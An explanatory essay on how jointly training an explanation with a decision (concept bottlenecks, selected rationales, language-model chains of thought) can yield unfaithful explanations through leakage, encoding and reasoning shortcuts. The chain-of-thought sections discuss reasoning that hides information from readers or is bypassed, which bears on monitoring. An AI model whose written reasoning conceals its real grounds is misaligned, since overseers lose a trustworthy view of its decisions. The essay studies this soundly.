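# What happens to explanations optimized alongside the decision they explain

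## Explanations that are part of the decision

Some machine-learning systems produce an explanation first and then base their decision on it. A bird classifier, for example, might score a photograph for features a birdwatcher would recognise, such as "black wings", and then name a species from those scores. Its developers train it to name the right species, using photographs whose species is known. Each time it names the wrong one, training adjusts the whole computation, including the part that produces the "black wings" score. After thousands of these adjustments, the score may still describe the bird's wings, or it may have become a measure of something else that helps identify the species.

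The same question arises for programs that pick out the words in a review that justify its rating, and for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In both cases, people treat an intermediate product of the computation as the reason for the result. The *explanation channel* is the part of a system that people read as the explanation. *Joint training* is training in which the signal for getting the decision right also changes the explanation channel.

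That signal is usually a gradient. A neural network has many adjustable parameters, and a loss function measures its error on an example as a single number. The *gradient* gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Software computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes the scores from the photograph, the species from the scores, and then the loss. The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus in the reverse order, which carries the species error back to the scores and then to the parameters that computed them. If a higher "black wings" score would have made the right species more probable, the part of the update that comes from the species error raises that score for similar photographs, whatever colour the wings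 are.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) describes a *stop-gradient* as an operation that passes values through unchanged in the forward pass and returns a gradient of zero in the backward pass. Inserting one between the scores and the species layer would not change the prediction for any given photograph, but it would keep species errors from reaching the parameters that produce the scores. Stop-gradients are one form of *training separation*, which is any arrangement that keeps some or all of the decision's training signal from changing the explanation channel.

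### Scores, selected words and written reasoning

The bird classifier is a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts human-named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write its prediction as f(g(x)), where a network g turns the photograph x into concept scores and a function f turns those scores into a label. Their bird task uses 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts and 200 species as labels. A medical version grades knee arthritis from x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

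Since f receives only the scores, a person can perform an *intervention*, replacing a predicted concept with its correct value to see how the decision changes. A radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is an artifact of the image can correct that score and see whether the arthritis grade changes. Koh and colleagues contrast this with models that use the concepts and the raw input together. In those models the input also affects the label directly, and correcting a concept does not remove that influence.

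Two sorts of error drive the joint version of the model. For one photograph with species y and concept values c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss is

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

where L_Y measures the error on the species, each L_C the error on one concept, and λ the weight of the concepts. With λ close to zero the system becomes an ordinary classifier in which one layer happens to have 112 units. As λ grows without limit, the concept labels alone come to determine the scores. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the joint bird model, so a given error on one concept counts a hundredth as much as an equal error on the species, although there are 112 concepts to add up. They describe the freedom this leaves as an advantage, because the model can refine its version of the concepts to predict better.

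The original concept labels in the bird data were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled black-winged. The "correct" label therefore describes the species and may not match a particular photograph. In the x-ray data, by contrast, two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

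*Rationale extraction* applies a similar idea to text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) uses two networks. The *selector* goes through a review and marks each word as kept or dropped, and the *predictor* classifies the review from the kept words alone. (The paper calls them the generator and the encoder.) In one of its examples, a beer review gives five stars for looks, and the explanation for that rating should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) writes the selector's output as a mask M of zeros and ones, and the predictor's input as Z = M ⊙ X, the words X with everything outside the mask blanked out. The predictor receives nothing else from the review, although the selector processes all of it before choosing which words to keep.

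Lei and colleagues trained the selector and predictor without labels for which words to select. The loss combined the error in the predicted rating with penalties for keeping many words and for scattering them across the text. In the bird classifier, concept labels at least pull each score towards the feature it is named after. Here, only the preference for short, connected phrases reflects what a person would accept as a reason. That leaves room for *degeneration*, in which the selector and predictor use trivial tokens as a code for the label.

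With language models, the explanation is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a single network that first samples a chain of thought c given the question x, then samples an answer a given both x and c. The answer can draw directly on the question, so the reasoning is not a bottleneck as it is in the other two systems. How much the answer depends on the reasoning varies with the task. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing something down, so they have to use the text as working memory on sufficiently hard problems. On easier problems, they may write it out of habit.

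Training often relies on an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer or result. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used nearly this kind of reward to train a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems. A program checked the final answer against the known solution or ran the submitted code on test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to responses that put the reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning said. For the successor model, R1, some rewards did. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the target language, to stop the reasoning from switching between English and Chinese, and a safety reward that covered both the reasoning and the answer. The helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning.

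All three systems differ from post-hoc methods, which fit an explanation to a frozen model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that in self-explanatory models, the explaining part generally influences how the predicting part is trained. A poor post-hoc explanation misdescribes a model without changing it, but under joint training the explanation and the decision can adapt to each other.

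### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

The backward pass needs an unbroken chain of smooth operations, and a model that writes text breaks it. The model picks one word at a time, a checker compares the last number with an answer key, and calculus has nothing to say about how that verdict would change if a parameter moved slightly. The *policy gradient* gets round the problem. Training samples a complete response, scores it, and makes it more probable if the score lies above some baseline and less probable if it lies below. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for language models, the reward minus the baseline multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of everything the model wrote. Split into reasoning and answer, as Tang and colleagues split it, the update is

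$$(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(c,a \mid x) \;=\; (r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) \;+\; (r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x,c)$$

Here r is the reward, b the baseline, π the probability that the model assigns to a text, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Every token of the reasoning therefore receives the same multiplier as the answer, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

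DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses to each question, took their average reward as the baseline and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the group. If all 16 keep to the format and four have the right answer, each of those four gets a multiplier of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. (The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model.)

A single reward for the final answer can reinforce errors in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. With sides of 5 and 12, this gives the correct perimeter, 30. The reward is positive, so the update raises the probability of every line, including the one with the 16. When careful reasoning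 ends in a wrong answer, the update lowers the probability of every careful line. Averaged over many samples, steps that tend to lead to right answers should become more likely relative to steps that do not, but a single reward at the end of a long text distinguishes them poorly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this among the field's open problems.

Rationale extraction faces the same obstacle because a selector either keeps a word or drops it. Lei and colleagues used the same formula, but with a cost to minimize instead of a reward to maximize. They sampled a selection and multiplied the gradient of its log-probability by the cost. Liu and colleagues instead sampled the selection with the Gumbel-softmax technique, which lets an approximate gradient pass through the choice.

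Deleting the first term on the right-hand side would remove the direct pressure on the reasoning. A reward based only on the answer can still change the reasoning text, an effect known as *spillover*. Korbak and colleagues point to shared weights as one cause, since the parameters that produce the answer also produce the reasoning.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse: *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision, and *plausibility*, how convincing it looks to a person. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not match the program's real grounds, that may be the worst possible combination, because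 the judge will rely on it.

People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its decision or is merely plausible. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need one, so human ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Users may also make better decisions with an explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

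Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any explanation fitted afterwards, and this applies directly to systems with a built-in explanation. They also call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, since any explanation simpler than the computation must leave something out. Testing is hard because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly. Researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the proxies' results can vary by task and model.

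Barez and colleagues break the faithfulness of a chain of thought into several conditions. Each step must affect the answer, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something unstated, such as a hint in the question that the model copied. The account must also include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. The remaining condition, soundness, requires the steps to meet the normal standards of good reasoning. It fits the idea of faithfulness less well, because a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning would show bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still count soundness as a necessary condition.

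The causal conditions also apply to the other two systems, where the architecture partly determines whether they are met. Concept scores certainly cause the species prediction, since nothing else reaches it, but a score called "black wings" may respond to something other than wings. A selected phrase is certainly all that the predictor received, but it doesn't show why the selector, which had the whole review, chose that phrase. Written reasoning is not guaranteed to cause the answer or to be the only input used to produce it.

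### Information in bits

*Mutual information* puts a number on what an explanation channel carries. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit. In the account of Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, ruling out half of the probability yields exactly one bit. Suppose a photograph shows either a crow or a gull, with equal chances, and the classifier reports "black wings" for every crow and for no gull. The report rules out one of two equally likely species, so it carries one bit about the species. If the report came up equally often for both birds, it would carry none. If it were right nine times in ten for each, it would carry about half a bit. In symbols,

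$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where H(X), the entropy, is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after one learns Y.

The calculation uses only probabilities, not the meaning of the report. A classifier that reported "black wings" for every gull and never for a crow would supply the same one bit, and a species layer could use it equally well. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a correct yes or no about wing colour supplies at most one. A concept score, however, is a number with decimals, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. *Leakage* is the information in a score beyond what the true concept value would carry.

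## Why the shared objective does not require a truthful explanation

The bird classifier's loss has a general form. If g produces the explanation, f turns it into a decision, and c is the target for the explanation, where there is one, the loss for an input x with correct label y is

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{expl}}\big(g(x),\,c\big)$$

The bird classifier has a target for every concept score, while a rationale extractor has only penalties on the length and scatter of its rationale. In training with an outcome reward, the reward replaces the task loss, λ is zero, and f also receives the question.

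### Recoding the explanation

Suppose that λ is zero and that a bird classifier's scores happen to be accurate. Reversing the "black wings" score and adjusting the species layer to match leaves every prediction unchanged, and therefore the task loss too. The same holds for any reversible recoding φ. If g′ applies φ to the original explanation and f′ undoes φ before making the decision, then

$$f'(g'(x)) \;=\; f\big(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(g(x)))\big) \;=\; f(g(x))$$

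If the truthful version minimizes the task loss, so does the recoded one, as long as f can learn to undo φ. The gradient is zero at both. Even a species layer that only computes weighted sums can undo any reversible linear mixture of its 112 inputs, including mixtures in which no score corresponds to a single feature of the bird.

Some recodings discard information that the decision doesn't need. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives images of two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd or even. The intended concepts are the digits. A model that outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one gets every label right, even though it identifies a 7 as a 1.

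A selector has less freedom because it can only keep words that the review already contains, but nearly every review contains commas and periods. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that keeps one comma for one class and one period for the other, which lets the predictor recover the label almost perfectly. A penalty on length favours this code, because one comma is shorter than "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

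The argument also applies to written reasoning. If a language model wrote its reasoning in a private notation and answered just as accurately, it would receive the same outcome reward.

### One score with two targets

A positive λ makes it costly to reverse or exchange the concepts, but it doesn't make the truthful score the best one. The smallest possible case has one score z, one concept c and one label y, where c and y are each 0 or 1. Let the loss be

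$$\lambda(z-c)^2+(z-y)^2$$

Setting the derivative, 2λ(z − c) + 2(z − y), to zero gives the best score:

$$z=\frac{\lambda c+y}{\lambda+1}$$

| Concept c | Label y | Best z when λ = 9 | Best z when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With λ = 9, a person would read scores of 0.9 and 1.0 both as "concept present", and rounding the scores always gives the right concept. But the difference between the two scores reveals the label. If c and y are independent and each value is equally likely, the score carries one bit of information about the label, even though the true concept carries none. With λ = 0.01, the score is almost a copy of the label.

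When c and y differ, the truthful score z = c has a loss of 1. The compromise has a loss of λ/(λ + 1), or 0.9 when λ is 9, so training moves the score away from the truth even if it starts there. The gap between the two "present" scores is 1/(λ + 1), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. A narrow gap can carry as much information as a wide one because a later layer can stretch it. For example, 10(z − 0.9) turns 0.9 into 0 and 1.0 into 1. Only noise in the scores limits how small a usable gap can be.

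The network has no access to y when it processes a new photograph. It can only learn the average values of c and y for similar inputs, so those averages replace c and y in the formula. If the concept is certainly present and the label has a 70 per cent chance of being 1, the best score with λ = 9 is 0.97. The score therefore combines an estimate of whether the concept is present with a prediction of the label.

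The toy loss uses the score as the prediction, but a real bottleneck has a learned layer between the two, so the toy numbers don't carry over directly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports the same drift in a trained system. The task had two yes-or-no concepts, and the label was "yes" if at least one of them held. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept varied with the label and with the other concept. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's. If the two concepts are independent and each holds half the time, the true value of one concept carries about 0.31 bits of information about the label, and a score that completely revealed the label would carry 0.81.

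Parisini and colleagues define leakage by this kind of comparison. A score Ĉ has concepts-task leakage if it carries more information about the label than the true concept does, and interconcept leakage if it carries more information about another concept than the true value does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)$$

In the toy loss, the conflict disappears when c and y always agree, because the best score is then c for every λ. With many concepts, it disappears when the concepts together contain everything in the input that bears on the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) writes this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0 and argues that real datasets rarely meet it. For example, an animal classifier whose concepts omit scales will have trouble with reptiles. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that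 recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, which pathologists assess from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the "tumour grade" score can come to include information about metastases. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that such leakage is always harmful. A model without leakage loses accuracy when concepts are missing, and a leaky model can still respond properly to corrected concepts with suitable training. Both sides accept that joint training produces leakage, but they disagree about how much it matters.

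The task loss can therefore be indifferent to a truthful explanation or opposed to it. Recoding shows the indifference, and incomplete concepts create the opposition. (Researchers who study rewards for written reasoning draw a similar distinction between aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards.)

### Hidden information and bypassing

An explanation can carry information that its reader doesn't see (*hidden information*), as the score of 0.9 does. A different failure is that the decision doesn't depend on the explanation at all (*bypassing*).

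The bird classifier and the rationale extractor are strict bottlenecks, so the decision cannot bypass the explanation Z, because f has no other input. The decision can still ignore part of Z, as when a species layer gives "black wings" a weight of zero. But a strict bottleneck does not restrict what information Z carries. A decision computed from Z cannot contain more information about the label than Z does, so if a classifier's predictions carry more information about the species than the true concepts jointly contain, the concept scores must contain that extra information. Closing every other route to the decision therefore increases the pressure on the explanation to carry information about the label.

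Some designers relieve that pressure by giving f a second input taken directly from the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga describes several such designs, including hybrid models that add unlabelled units to the bottleneck. These designs can restore accuracy when concepts are missing, but they again allow f to bypass the concepts.

Both failures are possible in a language model. The model can reach its answer without using the reasoning it writes, and the wording of that reasoning can carry information that a reader would miss.

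Changing an explanation to see whether the decision changes only tests whether the decision bypasses the explanation. A system that encodes its decision as a comma or a period in the explanation passes this test, because replacing the comma with a period reverses the decision.

### A definition of encoding

Researchers who study selected inputs call this kind of hidden information *encoding*. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a system that distinguishes pneumonia from a common cold. Its explanation shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which fact appears.

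Puli and colleagues separate two things that an explanation reveals: the values of the selected inputs, and the fact that the system selected those inputs and not others. Write v for a set of inputs, a for their values, and E_v for an indicator that equals 1 when the system selects v. An explanation method is encoding if, for some set of explanations that occurs with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

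An explanation encodes if the label still depends on whether the system selected the inputs it shows, even after one knows their values. When an explanation does not encode, those values contain everything it reveals about the label, a property Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get".

Puli and colleagues also give a numerical example of their definition of encoding. The input is three fair coins, and the third acts as a switch. The label matches the first coin 90 per cent of the time if the switch lands heads, and the second coin 90 per cent of the time if it lands tails. The explanation displays whichever coin matters and omits the switch. Someone who sees only that the first coin landed heads should give the label "heads" a probability of 0.7, because the first coin is irrelevant half the time. Someone who also knows that the system chose to display the first coin can infer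 that the switch landed heads, and should give a probability of 0.9. Their measure of encoding is the mutual information between the label and the selection once the values are known, which is about 0.15 bits here. An explanation that displayed both the relevant coin and the switch would score zero.

Unlike the comma code, this explanation selects an input that matters, and it looks reasonable. It fails because it omits another input that determined the selection. Similarly, a medical system might show a heart scan for some patients with chest pain and a chest x-ray for others, but omit the blood test that determined which image was relevant.

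Avoiding encoding doesn't make an explanation useful. For example, a method that always displays the first word of a review cannot encode, because its selection never varies. The definition of encoding also applies only to selections of inputs. The leakage inequalities serve a similar purpose for concept scores. Puli and colleagues leave free-text reasoning to future work.

### Explanations that people misread

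Researchers commonly accepted a highlighted passage as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input, a standard the comma code meets. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call such cases *Trojan explanations*. The highlighted text does cause the decision, but by a mechanism its readers would not expect. The label may be encoded in the position or length of the highlight, in arbitrary tokens, or in the absence of evidence for any other class.

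In another of their cases, the highlighted word looks like a good reason for the decision. A fictional review calls a film an "interesting movie about the history of Iran" and adds that the writer was "only disappointed" that it was so short. Suppose that "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed" is, and that the selector learned from highlights made by people, who avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can then respond to "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor classifies the review as negative, and a reader concludes that the system merely misunderstood "disappointed".

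Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights might work as codes in practice. They trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from the pattern of kept and dropped words, without the words themselves. For a system like the one Lei and colleagues built, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, and 41 per cent of the time on news topics, where chance is 25 per cent. On a set of medical questions, it was no better than chance. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the pattern. If reviewers tend to put complaints at the end, the position of a highlight chosen only for its words will also reveal something about the decision.

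They conclude that faithfulness needs a further condition: the way an explanation produces the decision should match the way people think it does. This condition overlaps with the definition of encoding but isn't identical to it. The "Iran" case is encoding, because the selection of "disappointed" reveals more than the word itself does. Suppose instead that a system always displays the first sentence of a review, and that its predictor counts capital letters, which happen to be more common in angry reviews. Nothing is encoded, but readers would still misunderstand the decision. A statistical test can detect encoding from data alone, but whether readers misunderstand the decision depends on what they expect.

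### When labels are enough to fix the concepts

Recoding works because f adapts to whatever g produces, but fixing f in advance does not guarantee correct concepts. Neuro-symbolic systems fix f by combining a network that recognises concepts with hand-written rules, and their training usually supplies only the final labels. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) show in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that such a system can still learn a *reasoning shortcut*, their term for a set of learned concepts that fits the labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

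In their main example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should, but its explanation for stopping is false. This error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would drive on with people in the road.

Marconato and colleagues count the possible solutions. Let α be a way of replacing true concept values with learned ones, such as "pedestrian becomes red light". If the concepts are recoverable from the input and determine the label, the number of deterministic solutions that fit the labels perfectly is

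$$N=\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\big\{\,f(\alpha(c))=f(c)\ \text{for every } c \text{ in the data}\,\big\}$$

The truthful solution always counts, so N is at least 1. The labels identify the concepts when N is exactly 1. For the car, the case with neither a red light nor a pedestrian must stay as it is because only that case permits driving on. The other three combinations all mean "stop", so each can become any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. More data cannot reduce this number because every combination is already included. More generally, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, without further constraints, labels recover the true concepts only if each label follows from a single combination of concept values.

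The data and the architecture can add further constraints. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits separately and is given only their sum as a training label. In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), the training set contains just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 fits both sums. Training on products as well rules out that reading, but swapping 4 and 5 would still fit these two examples, because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. If the training set includes every pair of digits, sums alone are enough to ensure correct readings. Two copies of a digit d must add up to 2d, so the network has to read d as d.

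*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two concepts leaves every rule satisfied, training cannot detect the swap. A little direct supervision can break such a symmetry. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), the network learns what each digit looks like from one labelled image per digit, so only one reading fits both the images and the sums. This method depends on images of the same concept looking alike. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that it is harder to apply where concepts lack a clear visual form.

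A concept bottleneck also learns f, which adds many more solutions. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model also learns the rule. They also prove that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every model that fits the data as well as possible recovers the true concepts and rule, provided that spreading probability over several concept values never improves its predictions. The recovered concepts may still change places or swap their values, as long as the rule compensates. Task labels alone therefore cannot establish that the score named "black wings" is high for black wings rather than pale ones, so at least some concept labels are needed.

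These theorems assume that the concepts determine the label. When the concepts do, concept labels and task labels can agree, and enough concept labels will rule out the wrong solutions. The worked example with z violates this assumption, so it drifts even when every case has a concept label.

### Whether training uses the freedom

False solutions can exist without training finding them. A network may learn wing colour simply because it is easy to see and helps identify the species. A code between selector and predictor helps only once both networks use it, whereas the word "terrible" helps the predictor from the first update. Marconato and colleagues accept in their overview that models can learn the intended concepts even where shortcuts exist. They report that shortcuts are common in benchmarks, but it is hard to gauge how often they occur in real applications.

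Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments show that a preference for simple, easily learned solutions favours the true concepts only when nothing simpler would solve the task. They trained a concept bottleneck without any concept labels, matched each learned concept to the true one it resembled most, and scored the model from 0 to 1 on both labels and concepts. On the task of adding two digits, which has no shortcuts, it scored 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for concepts. On the odd-or-even task, it scored 0.90 for labels but only 0.09 for concepts. A system that already had the correct odd-or-even rule scored 0.99 for labels but still only 0.43 for concepts. The models tended to merge different digits into one concept. The task requires only the distinction between odd and even, which is simpler than distinguishing ten separate digits.

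These experiments used handwritten digits and computer-generated shapes, so they cannot settle the question for a pretrained language model. Such a model already writes reasoning that resembles human explanations when outcome training begins. If its correct answers already come from the steps it writes down, the reward reinforces those steps, and a private notation would have to arise by chance before the reward could strengthen it. This is a good reason to expect little drift when the reward depends only on the answer. There is less reason to expect this when misleading explanations receive more reward, because training then pushes the model away from the reasoning it started with.

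Pretraining also does not guarantee that a model's explanations start out complete. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews containing one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. A closing sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment about the film and all the words on which the selection depended. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the model selected the correct adjective but did not list the closing sentence that determined which one applied to the film. As in the coin example, the explanation omitted the switch, here without any joint training on the task. However, the reviews followed a fixed template and the model was listing words rather than reasoning its way to an answer, so the result is little evidence of how often written reasoning omits a decisive step.

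## How label information enters concept scores

Joint training was one of three methods that Koh and colleagues compared on bird images and knee x-rays. The other two don't use the label error to train g, the network that produces the concept scores.

*Independent* training fits each network to the true values, with no contact between the two:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f L_Y\big(f(c),y\big)$$

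Each loss is a sum over the training examples. While f trains, its inputs are the true concept values, such as a plain 1 for "black wings". In use, it receives the scores from g instead. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to the scores that g produces:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x)),y\big)$$

This lets f adjust to g's errors. Joint training trains both networks at once to minimize the weighted sum of label and concept losses given earlier, so g can also adjust to f.

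Sequential training corresponds to the limit of very large λ. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for their 36,369 x-rays and λ = 0.01 for their 11,788 bird photographs, because these values gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. They report root-mean-square error for the x-rays, with arthritis graded from 0 to 3, and the share of wrong answers for the birds.

| Training | Arthritis grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
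|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 0.175 | – |

On x-rays, joint training matched sequential training, and both did slightly better than an ordinary network trained without concepts. On birds, training the concept scores without the species error reduced accuracy. The independent and sequential models misidentified about 24 per cent of the birds, against 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. Joint training closed about two thirds of that gap and predicted the concepts slightly more accurately. It seemed to offer a readable explanation with a small loss of accuracy.

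The joint model also outperformed an ordinary network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, while the joint and independent models each misidentified 48 per cent.

Interventions gave the first sign of a problem. Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues replaced all ten scores with the true values, the independent model went from the highest error of the three to the lowest. A joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse with the true values than with its own scores. Part of the explanation is that the independent model's f was trained on true values, so corrections give it the kind of input it was trained on. The other models learned to predict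 from scores, which may not mean the same thing as true values.

### How a correct score can carry the label

Concept accuracy treats each score as a yes or a no, but the species layer can use the exact value. In the joint bird model, the species layer receives the *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that g assigns to the concept. A logit can be any number, and concept accuracy counts every positive one as "present".

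Suppose that the model often confuses two black-winged species, and that g gives photographs of both a logit of 4 for "black wings", which corresponds to a probability of 98.2 per cent. Both predictions are correct, and the concept loss for each is only 0.018 (the negative natural logarithm of the probability). If the species layer gives this logit a larger weight for the first species than for the second, a higher logit favours the first species. The species error therefore pushes the logit up for photographs of the first species and down for photographs of the second.

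Training might then settle on a logit of 6 for the first species and 4 for the second. Raising the second to 6 would reduce its concept loss from 0.018 to 0.002. With λ = 0.01, that lowers the total loss by less than 0.0002, far too little to outweigh a species error. If the weights for the two species differ by 1, the gap between the logits multiplies the odds of the first species against the second by e², or about 7.4. The model still correctly predicts black wings for both birds, but the exact score now helps to tell the two species apart, much as scores of 0.9 and 1.0 revealed the label in the earlier toy loss.

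Concept accuracy is a poor guide to how much label information enters the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues compared two joint models on computer-generated images of shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had perfect concept and label accuracy to three decimal places. When they replaced all the scores with the true concept values, the model with λ = 0.1 still predicted the labels perfectly, but the one with λ = 0.01 was right only about a third of the time. The form of the score also mattered. On a small synthetic task with λ = 5, two models each predicted more than 99 per cent of the concepts correctly. The same replacement did not reduce label accuracy in the model whose label predictor read probabilities, but it reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points in the one whose predictor read logits.

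### Scores that predict better than the true concepts

In a strict bottleneck, a label predictor that does better than the true concepts allow must be getting extra information from its scores. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) applied this test to the knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained a single-concept model for each of the ten concepts and compared it with a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of the same concept.

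| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was almost as accurate with one concept as with ten, and the choice of concept hardly mattered. A score named after bone spurs had become a general estimate of the arthritis grade. Margeloiu and colleagues used the same λ as Koh and colleagues, so an unusually weak concept loss was not the cause. Removing nine concepts is an extreme case, however, because the one remaining score has to make up for a great deal of missing information.

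With all ten concepts, the test can't detect leakage because the oracle's error falls to 0.16, far below that of any model that predicts from the x-ray. It can't detect leakage in the bird data either, because the cleaned attributes completely determine the species. A model that beats the oracle must have leakage, but one that doesn't may still have it.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the sequential and independent models performed about as well as the oracle. There may be a small difference between the two, since in their figures the sequential model had a lower error than the independent one for all ten concepts and never did worse than the oracle. Both models use the same g, so the advantage must come from fitting f to the scores. Some of it may come only from f learning how reliable the scores were, but some may come from information in the scores that the true concept lacks.

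On the bird data, the researchers measured how strongly each concept influenced the prediction and compared the pattern with the oracle's. Agreement (R², where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. The joint model's most important concepts are therefore a poor guide to which attributes distinguish the species.

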